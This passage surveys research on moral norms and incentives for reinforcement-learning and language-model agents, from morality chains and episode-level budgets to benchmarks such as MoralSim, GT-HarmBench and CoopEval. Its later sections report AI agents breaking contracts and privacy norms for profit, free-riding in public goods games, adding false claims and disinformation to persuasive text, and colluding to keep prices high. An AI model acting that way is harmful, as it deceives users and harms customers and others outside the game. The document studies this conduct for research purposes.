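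Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues develop this approach in their February 2026 article on provably incentivising alignment with value systems, and show that the car behaves differently under different rankings. The article also covers only one agent. With several agents, the return each gives up for a value would depend on the others' policies, so the weights would depend on them too.

### Ordered norms in MoralityGym

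The car has a policy that satisfies both moral values. The trolley problems in MoralityGym usually offer no such policy, so the ranking has to decide which norm gives way. Rosen and colleagues call their ranked list of norms a morality chain. Each norm $i$ receives a score $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for how well a policy complies with it on average, and the overall score is the weighted average of these. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each norm above it has the weight

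$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of norms and $\beta$ is the smallest difference in compliance that should count. At $\beta = 0.01$, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would have a weight of 20,200.

In one scenario, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three other people, or push one bystander in front of it, which saves everyone else. One norm forbids causing harm by direct personal action, and the other requires as little harm as possible, measured as the number of deaths divided by five. The overall scores depend on which norm comes first.

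| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm first | Minimising harm first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Do nothing** | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| **Divert the trolley** | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| **Push the bystander** | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

One action is best under either ordering of the norms, but differences on lower-ranked norms can have little effect on the overall score. If avoiding personal harm comes first, doing nothing scores only 0.002 less than diverting the trolley, although two more people die. A designer therefore also needs the score for each norm.

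Rosen and colleagues compared several training methods, and the best in every scenario they report was also one of the simplest. It applies a fixed penalty, subtracting a constant multiple of the moral cost from the task reward, much like a moral weight. Its scores should be compared with those of an agent that moves at random. In a scenario where the agent could also sacrifice itself, random play scored 0.955, the fixed penalty 0.996, and training on the task reward alone 0.192. Two methods designed to keep costs below a limit scored 0.849 and 0.625, both worse than random play. In a harder scenario, Switch7, random play scored 0.051 and the fixed penalty 0.786, which is much better evidence that the agent had learned the norms.

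Like other strict rankings, morality chains cannot represent a choice like Sophie's. They also apply to one agent at a time.

### Norms for a whole team

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains*, Rosen (2026) proposes extending the idea to teams. The paper is a doctoral research plan and has no results for teams yet. Each norm in a team morality chain would apply to the agents' joint behaviour, and the task reward would rank below every norm. For example, robots in a disaster zone would put out fires and evacuate casualties only in ways that never harm a human. Rosen also aims to derive weights large enough to enforce the ranking, at least for deterministic policies.

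A norm on joint behaviour could express duties that the moral value signature handles badly. For example, it could require the two walkers to clear the heavy branch together, so that both would be at fault if they walked past.

But Rosen's teams are cooperative, and the plan measures success by the sum of the agents' returns. Self-interested agents might still abandon the best joint policy. Under a team norm against throwing litter, civility would count as the right conduct for the two walkers, but each would still gain 1.08 by breaking the norm unless it also changed their individual rewards.

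### Average conduct and single episodes

Suppose one agent kills a harmless animal in every tenth episode, and another kills ten in one episode out of a hundred. Both average 0.1 killings per episode. If each killing carries the same undiscounted penalty, their average moral returns are equal whatever weight the moral reward is given, even though the second agent sometimes kills ten animals in a single episode.

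In August 2026, *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* argued that both training and testing should judge each episode separately, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. The researchers trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing passive creatures is an easy way to get food. They gave one agent a budget of one killing per episode and trained it to maximise

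$$U = g(v)\,R - v,$$

where $v$ is the number of killings, $R$ is the game score, and $g(v)$ is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it. For a game score of 34, $U$ is 34 with no killings, about 32.9 with one and about −1.9 with two. At each step, the agent received the change in $U$ as its reward, and it could see its running totals, so it knew how much of the budget was left.

The table compares this agent with two others that had similar average game scores. One had a limit on its average number of killings, and the other received a fixed penalty for each killing.

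| Training | Average game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Budget for each episode** | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| **Limit on the average** | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| **Fixed penalty** | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

An agent with no restrictions scored 37.1 and killed in 95% of episodes. Showing running totals to an agent with a fixed penalty hardly improved its worst episodes, so the budget agent's advantage came from its objective. These results come from one environment with one agent and three training runs per setting.

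The budget agent still killed a creature in about half its episodes, so keeping within a budget is different from obeying a norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition of norm compliance allows no violations, so averages can hide them only when a designer accepts an approximate result. Before the score is divided by 201, a MoralityGym policy that broke the higher of two norms in 0.4% of episodes would lose 0.8, but could gain up to 1 by complying better with the lower norm. The benchmark's standard test of 100 episodes would also miss such a violation two times out of three.

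Some harms build up over more than one episode. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish between evaluating each step, each whole episode and the long-run average. The best policy is the same under all three if harm is proportional to the quantities involved, but can differ if it is not. In their example, a small company assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances, and harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

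The most skilled worker absorbs an average of 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily danger point but adds up to a dangerous 525 over 30 days. Sharing the task with the next most skilled worker would lower that total, but the second worker would absorb 28 on each day they did it, which is above the daily danger point. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a responsible employer has to consider all the timescales at once, which existing methods do not do.

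## Moral motives and reciprocity among the agents

A designer who cannot change a game's rewards may still be able to choose what kind of agent plays it. Kollock's motivational and strategic solutions both work this way, without changing the game's rules.

### Four moral motives

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that learn from an intrinsic reward, which each agent computes from the players' payoffs or actions. This reward replaces the agent's own payoff, whereas Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a moral reward to it. If $R_M$ is the moral agent's payoff in a round and $R_O$ is its opponent's, the four basic rewards are:

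- **Utilitarian:** $R_M + R_O$, the total payoff.
- **Deontological:** $-\xi$ for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **Equality:** $1 - \dfrac{|R_M - R_O|}{R_M + R_O}$, which is 1 when the payoffs are equal.
- **Kindness:** $\xi$ for cooperating, whatever the opponent does, and 0 for defecting.

Tennant and colleagues set $\xi$ at 5, about as large as the highest payoff in their games. The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on outcomes, while the deontological and kindness rewards depend on actions. The researchers treat equality and kindness as virtues, and acknowledge that all four rewards are very simplified versions of the underlying ethical theories.

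### The same motives in the civility game

Suppose the two walkers play the civility game every day, each day's returns count as the payoffs of one round, and being ethical counts as cooperating. Three of the rewards depend only on what happens that day. One walker would receive the following.

| Walker's reward | Both ethical | Only the other is unethical | Only this walker is unethical | Both unethical |
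|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Utilitarian** | 10.60 | 10.75 | 10.75 | 10.90 |
| **Equality** | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| **Kindness** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Utilitarian walkers would both be unethical, because each unethical choice adds 0.15 to the total. That total counts only the two players, though. If each unethical choice also caused other people on the street a combined loss of more than 0.15, a utilitarian who counted that loss would always be ethical. A selfish walker would need an incentive of 1.08.

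An equality walker does best by doing what the other walker does. Both being ethical is an equilibrium, as is both being unethical, and in a third each chooses between the two at random with equal odds. The reward doesn't favor the ethical equilibrium. Each day's reward also depends only on that day's payoffs, so two walkers who took turns throwing litter at each other would get only 0.81 a day, even though their payoffs would be equal over every two days.

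The kindness reward makes the ethical policy dominant because the designer has already decided which policy counts as kind, and the game's payoffs play no part. It is in effect the praise from a moral value signature without the agent's own reward. If a designer added the kindness reward to the walker's return instead of replacing the return with it, any $\xi$ above 1.08 would be enough to make the ethical policy dominant.

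Under the deontological reward, a walker loses 5 for being unethical the day after the neighbour was ethical. If the neighbour was unethical, either policy earns 0. In equilibrium, each walker is therefore ethical the day after the neighbour was ethical, but may choose either policy the day after the neighbour was unethical. If both copy what the other did the day before, two walkers who start out the same way, ethical or unethical, stay that way. If only one starts out unethical, they take turns being unethical forever. All three patterns earn both walkers zero, the highest possible deontological reward.

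This norm is weaker than the one in the civility signature, which forbids throwing litter at anybody, including someone who threw it yesterday.

Tennant and colleagues also combined equality and kindness, with a weight $\beta$ on equality and $1-\beta$ on a kindness reward scaled to 1. If the neighbour is unethical, an ethical walker would get $0.81\beta + (1-\beta)$ and an unethical walker would get $\beta$. The ethical policy stays dominant if $\beta$ is below about 0.84.

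### Moral agents against selfish ones

Tennant and colleagues paired these agents with each other and with selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The agents in each pair used Q-learning for 10,000 rounds and could see both players' previous actions. The researchers repeated every pairing 100 times.

The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with each other in every run of all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma they also cooperated with selfish opponents, who exploited them every time. Results against selfish opponents were better in the other two games. The table shows how often a selfish agent and its partner ended up cooperating.

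| Selfish agent's partner | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Equality agent** | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| **Any other moral agent** | 0% | Over 40% | Over 55% |

It is odd that the deontological agent keeps cooperating with selfish opponents, because its reward is zero for either action after the opponent defects. Something other than the reward must explain this, perhaps the way the program breaks ties. A slightly different program might have produced an agent that retaliates.

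Equality agents were less cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, they and their selfish opponents always ended up defecting. Two equality agents defected together in half the runs, as one might expect when the reward is the same for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Equality agents also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, because the equality agents gradually became fully cooperative with longer training.

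Mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff in all three games. A utilitarian agent and a kind agent therefore have reason to act the same way, so the two motives could not be distinguished in the experiments, though they would lead to opposite actions in the civility game.

### Populations that choose their partners

An agent that always cooperates might do better if it could avoid exploiters. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested this with populations of 16 agents. Each agent chose a partner after seeing everyone's last move, and the two then played a round of the standard prisoner's dilemma. The agents included selfish ones, the four moral types and four antisocial types, such as one that tried to minimise the total payoff and one that received a reward for every defection. Each population had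 eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight.

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, with about 70% of players cooperating by the end. But 11 of the 16 agents (69%) in those populations had one of the four moral rewards, so the cooperation rate is roughly what we would see if the moral agents cooperated and hardly anyone else did.

With a deontological majority, cooperation settled at about 60%. The deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time, but they preferred to play with the most antisocial agents, who defected against them. This preference followed from their reward, which included a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated last time. Because agents acted at random in 5% of rounds, even a reliable cooperator defected by accident in about 2.5%. These accidents lowered a deontological agent's reward by an average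 of 0.125 per round if its partner had cooperated last time, but had no effect on it if the partner had defected. Deontological agents could therefore avoid the penalty by choosing partners that defected. As a result, the aggressive agents earned especially high payoffs, and the deontological agents earned the least of any type.

A designer who adds partner selection to a game should therefore check how a moral reward affects which partners agents choose, as well as how agents treat them. The signature penalizes throwing litter at an adjacent walker, so a walker could likewise avoid the penalty by staying away from other people. This is harmless on a street, but less so if the norm concerns patients or customers.

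Selfish agents mostly defected, except in the population with an equality majority, where the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents also cooperating about 40% of the time. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a selfish player does best by defecting against anyone who cooperates at a fixed rate. A more likely reason is that equality agents, who could see their partner's last move, tended to match the behaviour they expected. The selfish agent would then have benefited from cooperating because the equality agents reciprocated.

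### Moral rewards for language models

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, applied this approach to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies and against another learner, and reinforcement learning trained it to earn more of a utilitarian or deontological reward. The designer states the value as a formula that others can inspect, whereas most methods of aligning language models infer values from people's preferences between answers.

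The models learned strategies that fitted their rewards. The researchers also trained models on the game's own payoffs until they played selfishly, then switched to a moral reward, which could make a model unlearn the selfish strategy. Moral fine-tuning might therefore correct an agent that has already learned unwanted behavior, at least in a game this simple.

Some of the learned strategies carried over to other games with two players and two actions. But the utilitarian model kept cooperating even in a game where mutual defection gives the highest total. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to compare totals, since both rules lead to the same action in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection also gives the highest total in the civility game, so such a model might well behave ethically there even though its training reward favored defection. A designer could not rely on this,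 because nobody chose the rule the model was following.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained agents on examples instead of rewards. The researchers computed the best choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma for a selfish agent and for *homo moralis*, an agent from behavioural economics, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on each set of choices. *Homo moralis* gives weight $\kappa$ to the payoff it would receive if everybody acted as it does, and the remaining weight to its actual payoff.

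This motive is close to Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to follow the same rule, but it would not make the walkers civil. Facing an ethical neighbour, such a walker values being ethical at 5.30 and being unethical at

$$(1-\kappa)\,6.38 + \kappa\,5.45,$$

which is at least 5.45 for every $\kappa$ from 0 to 1. Facing an unethical neighbour, it values being ethical at no more than 5.30 and being unethical at 5.45. The question "what if everyone did that?" favours throwing litter, because both walkers get more when neither is civil. A model could therefore learn this motive perfectly and still behave badly.

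*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tested whether moral rewards in games affect conduct outside them. The researchers fine-tuned models on games presented as numbers, with no moral language, and then tested them in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which several players choose how much to contribute to a pot that benefits them all. Training on reciprocity between pairs did not reduce harmful actions, and the difficulty of the game also had to suit the model's ability. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game, so the transfer that the earlier study found among simple games may not extend much further.

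### How retaliation sustains cooperation

Selfish agents can also cooperate without moral motives if they expect to meet again. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. With a discount factor $\delta$ between rounds, cooperating is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. A player who defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore a best response if

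$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least one third. A less patient player takes the extra 1 now and accepts the loss of 2 in each later round.

The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they know, both defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

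The folk theorem generalises the argument. Work out the lowest average payoff to which the others could hold a player who responds as well as possible. If some pattern of play gives every player more than that, sufficiently patient players can sustain its payoffs in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so threats can support mutual cooperation at 3 each, as well as many less equal arrangements. (The name comes from the fact that game theorists knew the result before anyone published it.)

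In a Markov game, policies depend only on the current state, so agents can reciprocate only if the state records past conduct. In the 2023 experiments by Tennant and colleagues, agents saw both players' last actions. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used there, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.5, and theirs was 0.9. Cooperation between two selfish agents was therefore an equilibrium, but every such pair learned to defect.

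Learners may not reach the outcomes that are possible under the folk theorem. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies selfish agents that adjust how likely they are to cooperate after each of the opponent's possible last moves. In many populations, these agents drift towards always defecting. The study finds that variation in how fast individuals learn can prevent this, and that randomness in learning can have a similar effect. Both remedies leave the agents selfish and short-sighted, so a designer who controls how the agents learn but not what they want can apply them more easily than a new motive.

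### Why retaliation fails between the two walkers

If the walkers in the civility game have only the ethical and unethical policies, neither patience nor clever learning would help. Each can secure 5.45 a day by being unethical, so even under the worst available punishment a walker can get more than the 5.30 that the punishment is meant to protect.

Taking turns being unethical would also fail, because each walker would average 5.375, which is still below 5.45. In any equilibrium of the repeated game, each walker must average at least 5.45, so together they must average at least 10.90. That is also the most they can get in a day, and they get it only when both are unethical. So in every equilibrium, both walkers are unethical every day.

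A harsher punishment could change this. Suppose a walker could block the other's path and so hold it to an average of $m$. Civility could then survive if

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{1.08}{6.38 - m}.$$

If $m$ were 4.30, the discount factor between days would have to be at least 0.52. The blocking walker would also need a reason to carry out the block, because it takes time.

Retaliation raises a further difficulty, which also affects social dilemmas. The two factories that share a lake may keep it clean forever by each threatening to dump waste if the other does. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require a norm-compliant policy to avoid violations in every state, including the state after the other factory has dumped. A policy of dumping in revenge fails that requirement, so the equilibrium is ethically deficient by their definition even if no waste ever reaches the lake. The definition may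 be too strict here, or a standing threat to poison a lake may itself be a moral problem.

Repetition adds better equilibria to the game, but reciprocity cannot remove the original deficient one. If both factories dump in every round regardless of what the other has done, neither gains by stopping alone. A structural solution, by contrast, aims to eliminate that equilibrium.

### When third parties can help

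People outside the game can impose losses that the walkers cannot impose on each other. Suppose the residents of the street let civil walkers use a short cut worth $b$ a day, and permanently withdraw it from anyone they see being unethical. If they notice an unethical walker with probability $q$ each day, being ethical is the better policy when

$$b \;>\; 1.08 \times \frac{1-\delta(1-q)}{\delta q}.$$

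At a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of exclusion deters unethical behavior only if the short cut is worth more than 1.20 when the residents notice everything, or more than 1.56 when they notice one unethical day in four. At the lower detection rate, a single fine would have to exceed 4.32. Exclusion can be much milder because it lasts and because a walker who escapes notice today may be caught tomorrow. But a walker who has lost the short cut for good no longer has a reason to be civil.

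This arrangement is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which people treat an agent according to its reputation for how it treats others. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) is adapting the idea to populations of learning agents, with third-party observers who assign reputations according to social norms. The choice of norm is crucial for the walkers, because if observers judged them by their combined payoff, the unethical walkers would have the better reputation.

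Punishment is often costly, which gives each observer a reason to leave it to others. *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (2010) models this in a public goods game with four types of player. Cooperators contribute but never punish, "moralists" contribute and punish, defectors do neither, and "immoralists" punish non-contributors but don't contribute themselves. Punishment can promote cooperation in such games once the factor that multiplies contributions is above a threshold. The model assumes that punishers correctly identify who did not contribute.

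Punishment may not sustain cooperation among artificial agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four small language-model agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent could put up to 20 tokens a round into a pot, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each agent. When the researchers let the agents pay to punish each other, contributions fell slightly. With models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the agents that contributed more received more punishment.

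Sanctions like that would make matters worse on the street, because the incentive to be civil depends on how much more often the guilty are punished than the innocent. Suppose witnesses can impose a fine of 5 and catch half of all unethical walkers. If they also fine one ethical walker in ten by mistake, unethical walkers lose 2 more on average than ethical ones, well above the temptation of 1.08. If they wrongly fine three in ten, the difference falls to 1, and selfish walkers go back to throwing litter.

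## Language-model agents under incentives to do wrong

Tennant and colleagues wrote the motives of their Q-learners as a formula, but nobody does this for a language-model agent. Its developer trains the model on text and on people's judgements of its answers, and whoever deploys it describes a task in a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models that score highly on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively when they work as agents and face conflicting goals or social pressure.

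### MoralSim

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) introduced MoralSim, the most direct test of such agents in a moral dilemma. The model plays John, who makes a simulated business decision every month, as does his counterpart, Kate. In one setting, they are business partners who have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, they run rival AI companies and can train their products on people's private emails and chats. In the third, they sell a cleaner advertised as environmentally safe and can switch to a cheaper, harmful formula.

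Each setting comes in two versions. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. In a month with 88 customers, John's profits are as follows.

| | Kate keeps the norm | Kate breaks it |
|---|---:|---:|
| **John keeps the norm** | 44 | 22 |
| **John breaks it** | 66 | 30 |

Both firms could keep the norm, but breaking it is the dominant strategy in any single month, so the game is a sequential moral dilemma. The prompt doesn't specify a last month, so patient firms could also sustain good conduct by threatening to retaliate. With 88 customers every month, grim trigger would sustain it at a discount factor of about 0.61 or more.

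The second version is a public goods game, in which John decides how much to report or contribute. The usual game multiplies contributions by a factor above 1 before sharing them out, but in the MoralSim prompts the two players only split what they paid in. If John reports earnings of 93 and Kate reports nothing, he pays in 93 and gets back 46.50. Their combined income is the same whatever they do, so this version, like the civility game, is a moral dilemma but not a social dilemma. Honesty costs each player money without making the pair richer, and even patient partners gain nothing on average by keeping each other honest.

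Backmann and colleagues tested nine models and gave them no explicit goal. Kate either always kept the norm or always broke it. In half the runs, John went bankrupt if he ended any month with less than 20. The researchers also ran both games without a moral setting, and repeated each of the 32 combinations five times. The morality score is the share of months in which the model kept the norm. In the public goods game, it is instead the average share of the required amount that the model contributed. The last column covers months in which at least one available choice would have bankrupted John.

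| Model | Morality score, neutral setting | Morality score, moral settings | Dangerous months survived, moral settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 32.8% | 76.3% | 51.9% |
| **GPT-4o** | 20.1% | 68.1% | 53.9% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 34.0% | 55.8% | 75.9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 19.9% | 48.7% | 72.0% |
| **o3-mini** | 20.1% | 46.9% | 69.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 17.8% | 30.1% | 90.0% |
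| **DeepSeek-V3** | 5.6% | 22.7% | 90.3% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.7% | 15.3% | 98.9% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100% |

Every model behaved better in the moral settings, by 25 percentage points on average, but none behaved well consistently. Scores also differed greatly between the two games. Averaged over the moral settings, o3-mini scored 16% in the prisoner's dilemma and 77% in the public goods game, and GPT-4o scored 50% and 86%. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models score higher in the public goods game because it allows partial contributions, and that the prisoner's dilemma may make a harmful option look legitimate by listing it explicitly. Concern for joint profit cannot explain the difference, because good conduct raises joint profit only in the prisoner's dilemma.

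Most models kept the contract more often than they protected the environment, and protected users' privacy least, so they treated a business partner better than people outside the game. But the other player, Kate, is a partner in the contract setting and a competitor in the other two, so the relationship between the players may matter more than who is harmed.

Kate's conduct strongly affected some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79% when she kept the norm and 32% when she broke it. In the public goods version of the contract, DeepSeek-R1 always reported honestly to an honest partner, but its score fell to about 9% with a dishonest one. GPT-4o did the reverse in the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma. It respected privacy in 30% of months when its rival also did, and in 61% when its rival did not.

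The threat of bankruptcy lowered every model's score. It cut Claude's from 58% to 18% in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the public goods game Claude's score stayed at about 74%. The difference may be because the prisoner's dilemma leaves less room for error. If only one firm keeps the norm, it gets a quarter of the customers and goes bankrupt in any month with fewer than 80 customers. In the public goods game, an honest partner facing a liar keeps half of its own earnings and survives if it earns at least 40.

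Breaking the norm was always a best response to Kate's fixed policies, but Backmann and colleagues did not test whether any pair of models had reached an equilibrium. They paired four models with each other in the environmental setting. Claude and GPT-4o remained fairly cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama rarely cooperated with anyone in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama was also the hardest to predict. The game, setting, opponent and survival risk explained 87% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's behavior but only 26% of the variation in Llama's.

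### Tests of newer models

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. The researchers used a language model to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each with the structure of one of six two-player games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each of fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, played a single round against a copy of itself, without seeing numerical payoffs.

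The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all cases and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, where the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. The prisoner's dilemma stories were built so that the harmful outcome, mutual defection, was the only equilibrium, and a program confirmed this for all 490. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, the models achieved it only 57% of the time.

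GT-HarmBench measures the players' combined payoff and contains no separate moral norm. The civility game's payoffs have the same order as those in Deadlock, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium and neither player can do better than this without the other doing worse. Cobben and colleagues left Deadlock out of the benchmark, but if they had included it, two models that threw litter at each other would have received a perfect score.

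*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models in four social dilemmas, but told them to maximise their own points. All the recent models defected almost every time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had cooperated in 75% and 59% of the GT-HarmBench prisoner's dilemmas. The studies also differed in other ways, such as how much reasoning they allowed, so the instruction may not account for the whole gap. Still, a model's score under one kind of prompt is a poor guide to how it will act under another.

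### Shared resources and public goods

MoralSim grew out of GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language-model agents harvest a common resource. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that smaller models kept depleting the resource despite good intentions. Their own experiment studies the opposite problem of getting agents to contribute their fair share, whereas GovSim requires restraint.

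In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose between two groups, one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. The members of each group then paid into a common pot, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. Including a separate allowance of 20 tokens for sanctions, each agent ended the round with 52 tokens if everybody contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

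Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4, and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. One of its explanations was that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

Contributing nothing is the equilibrium of the standard public goods game. The researchers derived this from the payoffs and observed o1-mini's contributions fall towards zero. They did not test whether the agents' policies were best responses in the repeated game with sanctions. The prompts included no norm about contributing, so free-riding counts as wrong only by the researchers' standard.

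Other results do not support the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. In CoopEval, recent models without extended reasoning also defected. In MoralSim, o3-mini and Llama scored nearly the same, although only o3-mini is a reasoning model. In GT-HarmBench, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas while using extended reasoning.

### Dishonesty that wins customers and votes

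The experimenters set the reward for wrongdoing in these games, but in El and Zou's experiments it depended on the approval of 20 simulated people. This audience compared two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or news post, and the researchers trained the models on the version it preferred. In some runs, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each version.

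The main value at stake was honesty. Besides the changes in sales and social media described earlier, the share of campaign statements with disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2% for one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for the other. In one sales pitch, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone.

The experiments do not establish that lying raised the models' win rates. One model's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate against the original model improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The other model's win rate improved by 5.9 points while its misrepresentation rate rose by only 0.3 points, so false claims can explain only a small part of that improvement. Real people also preferred this second model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

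El and Zou observed that dishonesty increased under competition but did not test for an equilibrium. To do so, they would have had to train one competitor with a strict penalty for false claims and check whether it lost customers to the others. If it kept its customers, the dishonesty would be a side effect of training that a designer could remove without making the model less competitive.

### Prices above the competitive level

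Cooperation itself can be wrong. If the two shops agreed to keep prices high, for example, they would break a norm against collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish et al. (2026) studied what they call autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level although nobody designed it to collude. Such collusion harms customers, who are not players in the game.

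Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested whether this can happen even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. If two sellers each have a cost of 4 per unit and charge 10, they split the market. A seller who drops to 9.90 nearly doubles its profit, and the same incentive to undercut exists at every price down to cost. The one-round equilibrium is therefore a price at or very near cost, and most standard learning algorithms end up there.

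Whether language models kept prices high depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents did so when they set a new price every period after reading the raw record of past prices, including the rival's. Other agents saw a summary of their own past profits and updated their pricing only every 25 periods, by assigning probabilities to a list of possible prices. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards cost.

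In some markets with different kinds of agents, one agent held its price high while the other learned to undercut it. The first then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues stress that such patterns need not be stationary equilibria. A designer who removed every ethically deficient equilibrium might therefore still see customers overcharged for a long time. An auditor would also need to check what information the agents receive and how often they act, because prices depend on these as well as on the prompt and the underlying model.

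*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models avoided competition by dividing several product markets among themselves, although they had no direct way to communicate.

### What carries over from the formal theory

The definitions apply well to language-model agents. A designer can still write a signature for honesty, check whether every agent is able to follow it, and compare the payoffs of honest and dishonest conduct. The prediction that agents will settle on best responses is less reliable, because a payoff described in a prompt is not a reward in the technical sense. A penalty directly changes a Q-learner's estimates, whereas a language model only receives a description of the penalty, and its earlier training determines how it responds.

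That training has evidently supplied some moral motives, since describing a choice as a breach of contract or privacy improved conduct in MoralSim. But no fixed weight on a moral reward fits the results. With 88 customers, John gains 22 by violating privacy if Kate respects it, and only 8 if she does not. An agent with a fixed moral weight should therefore behave at least as well against a violator as against a respectful rival. Without the risk of bankruptcy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected privacy in every month against the respectful rival and in only 25% of months against the violator. Its conduct looks more like reciprocity, where an agent breaks the norm in exactly the states where the other player has broken it.

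A language-model agent's policy is also harder to hold fixed, because it depends on the prompt, memory and interface as well as the model, which the provider can change or withdraw. Two of the 15 models in GT-HarmBench became unavailable before Cobben and colleagues could rerun their tests. The other 13 made their usual choices in 92% of the repeated runs, so an unchanged model behaved fairly consistently in an unchanged situation.

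Equilibrium analysis is more useful for predicting which models people will deploy. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. The average payoff in the unmodified dilemmas fell from 0.07 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, disappeared from the population. The models' owners were in effect playing the dilemma themselves, like the owners of the two walkers who must decide whether to train on moral rewards.

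### Do the models recognise a textbook game or a test?

Models may simply be repeating the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma from their training data. GT-HarmBench partly supports this explanation. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average. Adding numbers to the stories had a smaller effect in the same direction, lowering the rate of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points. Experiments that show only payoff tables therefore probably exaggerate how selfishly models would act in a realistic setting.

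But recognition cannot explain why behavior varies when the game stays the same. With a cooperative opponent and no risk of bankruptcy, GPT-4o kept the norm in every month of MoralSim's contract version of the prisoner's dilemma, but in 40% of months in the privacy version, which has the same payoffs. In the pricing experiments, some agents did not follow the textbook answer, which is to charge a price near cost.

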